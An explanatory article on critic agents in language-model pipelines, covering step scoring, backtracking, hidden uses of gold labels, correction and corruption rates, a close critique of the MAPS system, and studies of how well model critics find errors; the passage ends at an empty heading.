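# Critic agents in language-model pipelines: step scoring, backtracking and accuracy without gold labels

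## What a critic loop is and what "without gold labels" means

A critic agent is a language model instructed to check work instead of producing it. It reads a solution, grades the steps, comments on what looks wrong and sends weak steps back for another attempt. Developers add critics to systems that answer maths and science questions, write code or look up facts, hoping to catch mistakes in the first attempt. In ordinary use nobody has the correct answer, so a critic is only worth adding if it can improve answers without seeing an answer key.

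A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text one small piece, or token, at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system built around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, web access and other parts. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step usually depends on the ones before it, so an early error can make everything that follows wrong, even if the later reasoning is sound.

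In a critic pipeline, an agent is often just a model plus a prompt, meaning written instructions that give the model a role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the word more strictly, for AI that plans, carries out tasks of many steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. One model can fill several roles in a pipeline. A copy with the prompt "solve this problem" is the solver, which produces the reasoning and the answer, and another copy with the prompt "find the weakest step in this solution" is the critic. The pipeline passes text from agent to agent, and each agent's part of the work is a stage, such as describing a diagram or retrieving a formula. *MAPS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for science problems with pictures in which a critic scores four such stages.

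### The loop on one small problem

A school has 6 boxes of 24 pencils. It gives 38 pencils to the art room and splits the rest equally between two classes. How many does each class get? Suppose the solver writes:

1. 6 × 24 = 144
2. 144 − 38 = 116
3. 116 ÷ 2 = 58

Step 2 is wrong because 144 − 38 is 106. Step 3 divides correctly but starts with a wrong number. Each class should get 53 pencils, and that known correct answer is the gold label. A known correct verdict on a single step, such as "step 2 is wrong", is also a gold label.

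The critic now grades the steps, say 5, 1 and 5 out of 5, and adds a comment asking the solver to recheck the subtraction. The pipeline discards steps 2 and 3 and has the solver continue from step 1. Backtracking means discarding the work from a chosen step onward and generating it again from what came before. The solver writes 106, then 53. The critic grades the new version and finds no fault, so the loop stops.

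Each part of this process can fail separately. If the critic gives 116 full marks, it has missed the error, and the answer 58 goes out unchanged. If it faults the multiplication in step 1, it has raised a false alarm. It may also notice that 58 looks odd but blame the division, in which case the solver divides 116 by 2 again and gets the same answer. Finding the first wrong step is called localization, and it is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detection, localization and correction as three abilities that researchers should measure separately, because a model may have one without the others. If the solver had written 53 in the first place, a false alarm could have led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one, which is called over-correction.

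Not every loop goes back to a particular step. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correcting a finished answer from correcting during the reasoning, where the feedback concerns intermediate steps. Some methods also skip the written comment and just ask for a better version.

### Where the feedback comes from

The critic checking the pencil problem can be the model that solved it, a different model, or a calculator that computes 144 − 38. It matters a good deal whether the feedback rests on the model's own judgement, another model's judgement or outside evidence.

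Early critic loops took their feedback from different sources. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it until it reaches a set number of rounds or the comment contains a stop signal. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turns signals of success or failure, such as those from a simulated household or a program's tests, into written notes that the model reads before its next attempt. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model query a search engine or run code and then write its critique from the results.

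Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that self-checking degrades when the source of the critique has the same blind spots as the source of the answer, and that rereading cannot supply a fact the model lacks. A second model helps to the extent that it differs from the first, because models with shared biases tend to agree on the same error. Tools avoid these problems, but the model still has to interpret what a tool returns, and it can misidentify the cause of an accurate error message. Many tasks also have no suitable tool. Even in the pencil problem, a calculator can confirm that 144 − 38 is 106 but not that subtraction was the right operation.

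Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, named the first of these cases intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without new outside information such as tools, tests, documents or labels. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, keep it separate because an improvement after a search or a test run does not show that the model can recognise its own mistakes. Both papers also count comments from other models as outside feedback.

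A pipeline can run without gold labels and still not be intrinsic, for example if it uses a second model, a search engine and a calculator. If all the agents in a pipeline are copies of one model with no outside information, the process is closer to a model rereading its own work than the agents' different titles suggest.

### How gold labels get in

When a critic loop uses gold labels, it usually does so in less obvious ways than putting the correct answer in the solver's prompt, which few researchers would do. A reader of a paper on critics has to look for these uses.

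The stopping rule is the most important. A loop that revises until the answer is right needs an oracle, a component that has the gold label and uses it during the run. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Between attempts, their program compared the agent's answer with the gold answer and reported whether they matched. The agent retried after each failure until it had failed three times in a row. Because it never saw the gold answer itself, Shinn and colleagues describe it as working without access to that answer.

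But even a bare "right" or "wrong" helps a lot. Someone guessing blindly on a four-option question will always be right within four tries if they never repeat an option and are told when to stop. The oracle also protects good answers. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a procedure cannot spoil a correct answer if it never revises answers known to be correct. A critic working without the label has no such protection. Kamoi and colleagues class oracle set-ups as unrealistic because nobody could use them in practice, and Huang and colleagues traced some early reported gains to them. Researchers can reasonably run an oracle version as a comparison if they say so. Gou and colleagues did this, marking with a star the results in which only wrong answers went back for correction.

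A single paper can include loops with and without gold labels. In Reflexion's household game, one version had the model write a reflection if the same action brought the same response more than three times, or if the attempt ran past 30 actions. That rule needs no answer key. For programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. Tests are a borderline case because a benchmark's hidden tests define which programs count as correct, so a loop that uses them is using gold labels in another form. Tests the model writes itself are not gold labels, though they may be wrong.

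Gold labels can also enter through the critic's training data. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a critic on problems with known outcomes to predict whether a response is correct, then uses its scores in place of the missing labels on other problems. A method's name may not show whether it uses labels. *SAGE* (2026) has an agent called the Critic among several that evolve together, but in training on checkable problems, the Critic grades the quality of questions and plans, while a separate verifier with the ground truth decides what is correct. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a training set-up labelled self-critique, but the critique prompt contains the letter of the correct option. Even "self-improvement", as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, may include teacher models, verifiers and critics.

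Needing labels to train a critic is less limiting than needing an oracle, because the trained critic can grade new problems that have no answer key. A loop that needs an oracle to decide when to stop cannot run on those problems. However, someone still has to supply the training labels, and the critic may be less reliable on problems unlike those it was trained on.

The least obvious way for gold labels to enter a critic loop is through the choice of prompts and thresholds. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for feedback with Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on a sample of grade-school maths problems. After one round of revision, the model scored 43.5 percent with one wording and 58.0 percent with another. A developer who tries all three and keeps the best has used the gold labels of those problems, even though no prompt contains an answer. The same goes for deciding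 whether to send back steps graded below 3 or below 4. Reitich proposes using measured rates of repair and damage to decide when a revision is worthwhile, which also requires a calibration set, a batch of problems with known outcomes. If the developer tunes on one set and reports results on another, the reported score is fair, but the system still needed labels. If both sets are the same, the score is probably also too high. Worked examples in a prompt also add a little supervision, and Madaan and colleagues say that Self-Refine relies on theirs.

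Researchers can use labels to score an experiment afterwards without breaking the "without gold labels" condition, and they need those labels to measure accuracy. One way to check that labels were used only for scoring is to imagine deleting the answer key before the run starts. If every output would be the same, the system did not use the labels during the run. To rule out labels in training and tuning as well, the imagined deletion has to happen before anyone begins building the system.

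### Counting repairs and damage

Comparing accuracy before and after a loop gives only the net effect. Two rates measure the gains and losses separately. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong.

Reitich gives an example in which another model's worked solution takes the place of a critique. Llama 3.2 solved 500 arithmetic problems on its own, then solved them again with Mistral's solutions in its prompt. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, a correction rate of about 40 percent, but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, a corruption rate of about 27 percent. Its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. With the roles swapped, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its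 accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Reitich concludes that the two rates describe a particular operation on a particular set of problems and are not fixed properties of a model.

Papers use different names for the two numbers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls them RecoveryRate and HarmRate, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) pairs a correction rate with a "misjudgment rate". The denominators also vary, which is more likely to mislead readers. Stav and colleagues report changes as shares of all problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from wrong to right on 17.9 percent of a set of logic puzzles, but only about 24 percent of its first answers were wrong, so its correction rate was roughly 74 percent.

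The corruption and correction rates depend on the solver as well as the critic. A false alarm leads to a corruption only if the solver replaces its right answer with a wrong one, and a correct complaint leads to a correction only if the solver fixes the error.

A simpler alternative to a critic loop is self-consistency, in which the solver produces several independent solutions and the system takes the most common answer. Five attempts at the pencil problem might give 53, 58, 53, 53 and 48, and the system would answer 53. This requires no critic or gold label, and Kamoi and colleagues distinguish it from self-correction because the solver revises nothing. Like a critic loop, it uses extra computation. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, one round of the loop takes three calls to the model (answer, feedback, new answer) and two rounds take five, so the loop should beat a vote among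 three or five answers, not just a single attempt. A comparison at matched compute allows each method about the same number of generated tokens or operations. Counting calls only approximates this, since a critique can be much longer or shorter than a solution.

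## A critic that scores four stages: the MAPS system

MAPS is a system for solving science problems that include pictures. Its Critic scores each of the four stages, and the system then returns to the stage with the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Xi'an Jiaotong University in China, first described MAPS in March 2025. They revised the paper that November under a new subtitle, and it appeared at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The rule for going back and the agents' prompts are both published, so a reader can follow most of the loop in detail and see what the description leaves out.

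The March version had seven agents, one for each trait in a "Big Seven" theory of personality. The revised version has five agents and uses the better-known Big Five, with openness assigned to the Interpreter, for example, and neuroticism to the Critic. The revision also dropped a Manager, which decided the order of the work. The personality theory seems to matter little for the loop. None of the printed prompts mentions a trait, and the formulas represent a trait as a set of numbers added to the model's internal encoding of the picture, which outside users of a closed model like GPT-4o cannot change.

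In the main experiments, every agent runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, so the Critic is the same model as the agents it grades, with a different prompt. The MAPS agent named the Solver handles only the last of the four stages, which together do what a single solver does in a simpler system.

### The four stages

In an invented problem, a drawing shows a plank resting on a pivot, with child A sitting 2 metres to the left and child B somewhere to the right. The text gives A's mass as 30 kilograms and B's as 20. The solver has to find how far from the pivot B must sit to balance the plank. The answer is 3 metres, because 30 × 2 = 20 × 3.

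The Interpreter is prompted to describe the picture's shapes, positions and connecting lines objectively, so here it should write that A is 2 metres left of the pivot and B is an unmarked distance to the right.

The Aligner compares this caption with the text and the question, checking for contradictions and omissions. It then produces a single account that identifies the child on the left as the one with a mass of 30 kilograms.

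Next, the Scholar supplies the scientific knowledge, here the rule that mass times distance must be equal on both sides. In the paper's formulas, the Scholar searches a "structured knowledge memory", but its prompt restricts it to knowledge supported by the text and requires it to tag anything that needs an outside source. If the Scholar is only GPT-4o recalling physics from its training, then MAPS is a case of intrinsic self-correction, despite its five agents.

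The Solver works out the answer from the caption, the alignment and the knowledge. Its prompt also has it check the units and any stated conditions.

### How the Critic grades

When the Solver has finished, the Critic reads the work and grades it. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, slightly simplified:

f = M(p, l, s, a)

Here p is the caption, l is the alignment, s is the Scholar's knowledge and a is the answer. M is the Critic, and f is its list of four scores, one per stage. The Critic's inputs include no gold label, and Zhang and colleagues state that it works without one.

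The paper is inconsistent about the scoring scale, which runs from 0 to 5 in the main text, 1 to 5 in the Critic's prompt, and 0 to 1 in the revised formulas. Only the prompt defines the scores. Work gets a 5 if it withstands three counterfactual scenarios ("what if this were different?"), a 4 if it leaves at most one assumption to check, and a 3 if it needs two or three more pieces of evidence. Work with contradictions gets a 2, and work that fails a basic check gets a 1.

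This rubric mostly measures how well supported a stage is, which is not the same as whether it is right. A correct answer with a thin explanation can lose two points. A wrong number that every later stage copies faithfully creates no contradiction and may lose none. (How often critics' grades match real errors is a question for experiments, and MAPS does not include one.)

Along with the scores, the Critic writes a comment on each stage, modelled on Socratic questioning and meant to make the agent rethink its work without giving it the answer. The prompt supplies a question for each stage. For the caption it is "What geometric/spatial relations lack quantifiable descriptors?", meaning which positions in the picture need numbers. For the knowledge it is "Which concept dependency lacks literature anchoring?", meaning which idea needs a source. All four questions are about what the work lacks,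 not whether the values in it are correct, although another part of the prompt does instruct the Critic to check that the reasoning is consistent.

### Going back to the lowest score

The March version's loop works like this:

1. The Interpreter, Aligner, Scholar and Solver run in order.
2. The Critic scores the four outputs and comments on them.
3. If every score is 5, the system returns the answer.
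4. Otherwise the Manager goes back to the stage with the lowest score, and that agent redoes its work.
5. The process continues until every score is 5.

The revised version replaces the perfect score with a threshold, τ. It finds the stage k with the lowest score f_k (k* = argmin f_k) and redoes that stage if its score is below τ. Zhang and colleagues do not give a value for τ or explain how they chose one.

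Suppose that in the plank problem the Scholar gets the rule wrong and writes that mass *divided* by distance must be equal on both sides. The Solver then computes 30 ÷ 2 = 15 and puts B at 20 ÷ 15, or about 1.33 metres. The run might continue as follows, with invented scores:

| Round | Caption | Alignment | Knowledge | Solution | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1.33 metres | The Scholar corrects the rule and the Solver recalculates |
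| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | The Solver adds the missing unit |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 metres | The loop stops |

In this run the loop works as its designers intended, but it takes ten calls to the model (five in the first round, three in the second and two in the third), where plain GPT-4o would use one. In the second round, the critic also sends back a correct answer because it lacks a unit, which gives the Solver a chance to introduce an error.

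### What the printed design leaves open

The table is based on the assumption that the Critic grades the work again after each change, but in the March algorithm the Critic scores the stages only once, before the loop begins. If the program followed that algorithm literally, a score below 5 could never rise and the loop would never end, so the actual program presumably worked differently.

The revised algorithm moves the scoring inside the loop, but it now discards the work of the agent it reruns. Each pass runs all four agents on the original problem and then reruns the lowest-scored one. The next pass starts again from the Interpreter and overwrites that agent's new output. A sensible repair would be either to keep the stages before the lowest-scored one and redo the rest, or to redo everything. If the program redoes everything, MAPS is close to sampling whole new solutions until one gets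 high enough scores, and which stage scored lowest hardly matters.

The paper reports one run that fits the first repair. The problem concerns the electric field far from a dipole, a pair of equal and opposite charges. The Critic gave the caption 4, the alignment 4, the knowledge 3 and the solution 5. Its feedback faulted the knowledge stage for using standard formulas without citing them. The Scholar then wrote a longer derivation from Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, and the Solver worked out the answer again. The Interpreter and Aligner did not run again.

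The example ends there, without a second set of scores. The caption and alignment scores were still 4, so a rule that all four scores must be 5 would have required at least two more rounds. The example is also an odd choice for showing the benefits of backtracking, because the Critic had already given the solution the top score and a revision could do little more than document the answer better.

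Neither version of the algorithm limits the number of rounds, and the revised one runs "until convergence" without defining convergence. Requiring full marks at every stage is also strict. If a critic gave each flawless stage a 5 nine times out of ten, independently of the others, it would give all four stages a 5 only about 66 percent of the time, so about a third of flawless solutions would go back for another attempt.

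Later systems handle this more carefully. *SciDER* (2026), a system for automating data-based research, allows each agent two retries by default. Its critic also gives specific instructions for each change, so agents can revise one part without rerunning unaffected stages. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) also sets a limit, but reaching it does not count as approval. Instead, the critic passes the case to a person, with the proposed answer, the checks it failed and the information still needed. Even an answer with a high overall score must pass a set of explicit checks to be accepted.

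MAPS can also restart from the wrong stage. It goes back to the stage the Critic scored lowest, which may not be where the first error is. If the Critic had given the Scholar's wrong rule a 3 and the resulting solution a 2, MAPS would have gone back to the Solver, which would have applied the same wrong rule and got 1.33 metres again. The paper also gives no rule for choosing between tied stages, although whole-number scores from 1 to 5 will often produce ties, as with the two 4s in the dipole example.

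*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) uses a different way to choose what to fix first. Its agents design the layout of material in a structure, and its critic checks each design against four criteria. When a design fails some of them, the critic addresses the highest-priority failure first. With a similar order, the MAPS critic could address suspected problems in the caption before those in the solution, whatever their scores. It would still have to detect the problem.

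### Checking a caption without the picture

The Critic's formula includes the caption but not the diagram or the original question. The question can still reach the Critic indirectly because the Aligner uses it, but the Critic gets information from the diagram only through the caption.

Suppose the Interpreter reads the 2 metres in the drawing as 3. The Aligner keeps that number, the Scholar gives the right rule, and the Solver correctly calculates 30 × 3 ÷ 20 = 4.5 metres. The four texts are consistent with each other, so a Critic that receives only those texts can give all four stages a 5 even though the answer is wrong.

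The program may show the Critic the picture, since formulas in papers often simplify what the code does. But even then, the prompt's question about captions would not help much, because the Critic can answer it by reading the caption alone. Answering it would reveal that a caption left out the distance, but would not require comparing a stated distance with the drawing.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that revision never makes matters worse. They define a quantity called free energy, which measures how poorly the system's working beliefs fit the problem and its answer, and argue that each update by the Critic either lowers it or leaves it unchanged:

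F(t+1) ≤ F(t)

where t counts the rounds. If this held, and F could not fall forever, the system would settle down. The key step in the proof, however, takes for granted that the redone stage "corrects suboptimal reasoning or improves knowledge alignment". That is the thing in doubt. A revision that replaces 3 metres with 1.33 does neither, and the proof has no step to rule it out. Nor would a settled F guarantee that the loop stops, because the stopping rule uses the Critic's scores and the proof does not connect them to F.

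So the case for the Critic has to come from the experiments.

### Results with GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues tested MAPS on three sets of problems that include pictures. MathVista has 1,000 questions in mathematics and general science. The version of EMMA they used has 300 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their selection from OlympiadBench has 1,262 competition and college-level problems in mathematics and physics.

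| Accuracy, percent | MathVista | EMMA | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 63.10 | 33.67 | 21.47 | 39.41 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 63.80 | 35.33 | 22.27 | 40.47 |
| MAPS with GPT-4o | 79.80 | 58.00 | 31.14 | 56.31 |

MAPS's average score is 15.84 points above that of GPT-4o with chain of thought, the best of the other models compared. MAPS also raised other models' scores on parts of EMMA, though by less. For example, the physics score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, rose by 12.4 points.

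The claim that MAPS beats human experts is much weaker. The March version gave the experts an average of 64.50 percent on EMMA. The revised version corrects this to 75.17, the average of their scores in the three subjects, but leaves their overall average at 52.73. Using the corrected EMMA score raises the overall average to 56.29 and cuts MAPS's lead from 3.58 points to 0.02. The experts outscored MAPS on two of the three sets and trailed only on MathVista, where they scored 55.90 percent. The figures for MAPS and GPT-4o are the same in both versions of the paper.

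The models in the comparison are also already dated. In *MAXS*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the small open model MiMo-VL-7B on MathVista. It scored 77.20 percent with plain chain of thought and no critic, only 2.6 points below the full MAPS pipeline on GPT-4o. Gains on a weaker model may not carry over to one that already makes far fewer mistakes.

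### What removing the Critic shows

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation on OlympiadBench, removing one agent at a time and running the rest to find out what each contributes. The percentages below come from the paper, except where marked, and the counts follow from those percentages and the sizes of the five subsets.

| Set-up on OlympiadBench | Accuracy, percent | Problems right, of 1,262 |
|---|---|---|
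| Full MAPS | 31.14 | 393 |
| Without the Critic | 24.09 | 304 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 22.27 | 281 |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 21.47 | 271 |
| Without the Aligner | 20.28 | 256 |
| Without the Scholar | 19.65 | 248 |
| Without the Interpreter | about 17.8 (recalculated) | about 225 |

The paper reports 15.05 percent for the run without the Interpreter, but its own subset scores work out to about 17.8. The Critic's row also contains an error. On the 56 Chinese math competition problems, removing the Critic lowers accuracy from 32.14 to 30.36 percent. That is a difference of 1.78 points, or one problem, but the paper reports 2.42. The Scholar's row has the same two scores and the correct difference. Neither error affects the Critic's overall figure of 7.05 points, and both remain in the revised version.

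Removing the Critic reduces performance less than removing any other agent, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has less impact than the others, but the table doesn't really support that ranking. Without the Interpreter, the Aligner or the Scholar, the system does worse than GPT-4o on its own. Removing a useful stage should at most undo the gain it provided, so a score below GPT-4o's suggests that the remaining agents were working with a broken pipeline.

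This could happen with the Interpreter because, in the formulas, the picture reaches the Solver only through the caption, while plain GPT-4o receives the picture directly. Removing the Interpreter therefore leaves the Solver without the picture, and the drop reflects that loss as well as the value of a good caption. The Aligner and Scholar also produce output that later agents' prompts rely on. The Critic's ablation is the cleanest of the four because the Critic comes last, so removing it leaves a complete pipeline that still produces an answer.

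Measured against plain GPT-4o instead, most of MAPS's gain on OlympiadBench comes from the Critic loop, and the division into four stages adds rather little by itself. The four stages without a Critic solve 33 more problems than GPT-4o answering directly and 23 more than GPT-4o with chain of thought. With the Critic added, MAPS solves another 89.

The difference of 89 problems is unlikely to be due to chance, since luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 22 if the two runs were independent. But 89 is a net figure, and the paper reports neither a correction rate nor a corruption rate. The loop might have corrected 89 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 150 and spoiled 61. The paper also has no ablation on EMMA or MathVista, where MAPS's total gains were larger.

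The bigger difficulty is that the full system uses more computation. MAPS makes four calls per problem without the Critic and at least five with it, and each return to an earlier stage adds more. Zhang and colleagues compare solving times across types of question but do not report tokens or the number of rounds, so readers cannot work out how much computation the 89 problems took. Voting among several runs of the four-stage pipeline, using the same total computation, might have solved some of them too.

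Extra computation does not always improve accuracy. In the *MAXS* paper, which reports token use, a method that explores a tree of possible steps with MiMo-VL-7B used about 2,400 times as many tokens as plain chain of thought and raised average accuracy over five benchmarks from 52.93 to 57.04 percent. Another tree search used even more tokens and scored only 48.80 percent. We therefore can't assume that any method with the Critic's budget would have matched its gain, though the MAPS experiments don't rule that out.

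A useful control would redo a randomly chosen stage as often as MAPS redoes the lowest-scored one. If accuracy rose by the same amount, the gain would come from the extra attempts rather than from using the Critic's scores to choose where to restart.

Zhang and colleagues report that most steps on MathVista need no second attempt, while on EMMA and OlympiadBench the Critic sends the most feedback to the Solver. They take this to mean that the Solver has the hardest and most error-prone job. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the Critic noticed a strange answer and attributed the error to the last stage when the real mistake was in the caption. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to mark the first real error in a sample of solutions and compare its stage with the one the Critic scored lowest, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

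## How reliable the critic's grades are

Researchers have tested other critics by having people mark the errors in a set of solutions and comparing those marks with the critics' verdicts. The results depend on what the critic has to judge, how long the work is and who wrote it.

### Three different judgements

A critic can decide whether an answer is wrong, find the first wrong step, or score how bad each step is. In the pencil problem, where the solver wrote 144 − 38 = 116 and ended with 58, the critic could reject the 58, point to the subtraction, or grade the subtraction 1 out of 5.

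A critic can reject 58 by solving the problem again and getting 53. To find the first wrong step, it has to check each line against the lines before it. To give a score, it also needs a standard, and reasonable standards differ. The last step, 116 ÷ 2 = 58, correctly divides a wrong number. A teacher who marks each step by itself would give it full marks, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Under that stricter rule, the subtraction and the division could both get the lowest score, and a loop like the one in MAPS would have to break the tie.

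A critic can make two kinds of mistake: false alarms (faulting correct work) and misses (passing wrong work). Researchers often call these false positives and false negatives, but they apply the terms in opposite ways. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, uses "false positive" for passing a flawed proof, whereas Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, use "false negative".

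### How false alarms add up

A loop that grades several stages and sends the work back if any one of them fails gives the critic several chances to raise a false alarm. If it faults a correct stage with probability a, and its errors on the n stages are independent, the chance that it sends back a flawless solution is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

For four stages and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, this gives about 34 percent, as in the MAPS example. The figure rises quickly with the number of steps:

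| False-alarm rate per step | 4 steps | 10 steps | 36 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| 5 percent | 19% | 40% | 84% |
| 10 percent | 34% | 65% | 98% |

To send back no more than 10 percent of flawless solutions, a critic must have a false-alarm rate per step of at most 2.6 percent if solutions have four steps, but only 0.3 percent if they have 36. Thirty-six steps is roughly the length of an error-free run by a software agent in one of the tests described below.

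Independence is a strong assumption. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate at each of four stages, the critic would send back only 10 percent of flawless solutions if its false alarms always fell on the same ones, and 40 percent if no solution got more than one.

A flawed solution gets through only if the critic misses the bad stage and raises no false alarm on the others. Suppose that out of 100 four-stage solutions, 80 are flawless and 20 have one bad stage, and that the critic misses 30 percent of bad stages and faults 10 percent of good ones. It sends back about 16 of the 20 flawed solutions, though in about 2 of those it has faulted only good stages. It also sends back about 28 of the 80 flawless ones, so nearly two thirds of the solutions it sends back were already correct. With a better solver that gets 95 of the 100 right, that share is close to 90 percent. The same critic therefore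 becomes less useful as the solver improves, and how much harm its false alarms do depends on how the solver responds to them.

### Checking mathematical solutions

Mathematics has the most developed tests of step-checking. A common one is ProcessBench, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes as a set of model-written solutions to problems from four collections of increasing difficulty, from grade-school to olympiad level. Each solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step, or as having no wrong steps.

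Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce built a harder successor. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions as correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared the grades from 29 models with the mathematicians' marks.

Critics that did well on ProcessBench often did badly here. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built to grade steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose open model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. These scores combine performance on flawed and flawless solutions, and a critic must do well on both to score high.

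The next table uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items a critic passes and the share of incorrect items it rejects. A critic that passes everything scores 50 percent.

| Balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify, percent | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
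| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 52.4 |

All four models were better at detecting whether a solution contained an error than at locating where the error began. Part of the difficulty came from the prompt. When the critic had to judge every step, and the researchers took the first step it marked wrong as its answer, GPT-5's score rose from 70.6 to 76.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 66.1. This prompt requires a longer critique, however, and some weaker models became less balanced with it.

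Weak critics mostly failed by passing incorrect steps. GPT-4.1 passed about 98 percent of correct steps but caught only about 14 percent of incorrect ones, so a loop with such a critic would hardly ever restart. Both percentages are calculated from the published averages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates were closer together. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 12 percent per step and a miss rate of about 21 percent, so the 10 percent in the earlier example is plausible. With an average of 9.3 steps per solution, independent false alarms would have led Gemini to fault at least one step in about 69 percent of flawless solutions, but its scores for whole solutions imply that it faulted at most 19 percent of them. Its false alarms must therefore have come in clusters, or mostly on the correct steps of solutions that also contained errors. The independence formula probably overstates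 how often a loop sends flawless work back, at least for this critic on this kind of problem.

Newer models do well on shorter and tidier material. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested several models on 100 artificial logic-style solutions of 7 to 10 steps. The strongest, Gemini 3.1, gave the right verdict on 94.1 percent of steps and found the first error 82.5 percent of the time.

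A critic can also give a correct verdict with a faulty explanation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how well models check proofs. When the models didn't have to explain their verdicts in detail, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 99 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 97 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 98 percent. When a verdict counted only with a correct detailed explanation, for both good and bad proofs, the scores were 71, 75 and 93 percent. The second set of scores is more relevant to a loop that passes the critic's comments to the solver.

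Naik and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania, tested six models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. The models had no reference solutions, as in ordinary use. Balanced accuracy ran from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt wording mattered more than which model was used. A strict prompt requiring step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points compared with other wordings, because it made the model reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a critic checking one step at a time can overlook the part of the proof that resolves an apparent gap. Step-by-step checking did help the strongest critics in Hard2Verify, but these results mean developers can't assume that a stricter or more detailed prompt will help theirs.

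Each critic also gave three verdicts on the same proof with the same prompt. On one of the three sets of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict all three times for only 76.8 percent of the proofs. For the rest, whether a loop stopped or continued would have depended on which of the three verdicts it received.

Naik and colleagues read the cases where a critic had passed a flawed proof and found two common patterns. Sometimes the critic repeated the faulty argument almost word for word and marked it valid. At other times it identified a missing justification, supplied one itself and gave the proof credit for it.

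### When the critic can see the solution

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether these problems disappear when the critic is given the correct solution. Six models from 2024 had to find the first wrong step in 1,002 incorrect solutions to grade-school word problems and about 2,000 incorrect solutions to harder problems.

| First wrong step found, percent | Grade-school, no solution shown | Grade-school, solution shown | Harder, no solution shown | Harder, solution shown |
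|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18.3 | – | 9.5 | – |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 21.9 | 28.5 |

Seeing a reference solution raised most models' scores by 4 to 15 points, but they still missed many first errors. On the grade-school problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Math's score. The reference often differed from the student's solution, with fewer steps and different variables, so the critic could not simply compare them line by line. When a model rewrote the reference to follow the student's approach, GPT-4o's score on the harder problems rose from 43.7 to 49.4 percent.

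A model's ability to solve a problem had little to do with its ability to find the error in someone else's solution. These models are old now, and the results for newer ones suggest that their successors would score higher. But the MAPS Critic uses GPT-4o, which here found the first wrong step in about half of the easy problems and two fifths of the harder ones. The Critic's job is easier because it has only four stages to choose from, but harder because its problems depend on pictures and it may be given only a caption.

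### Grading on a scale

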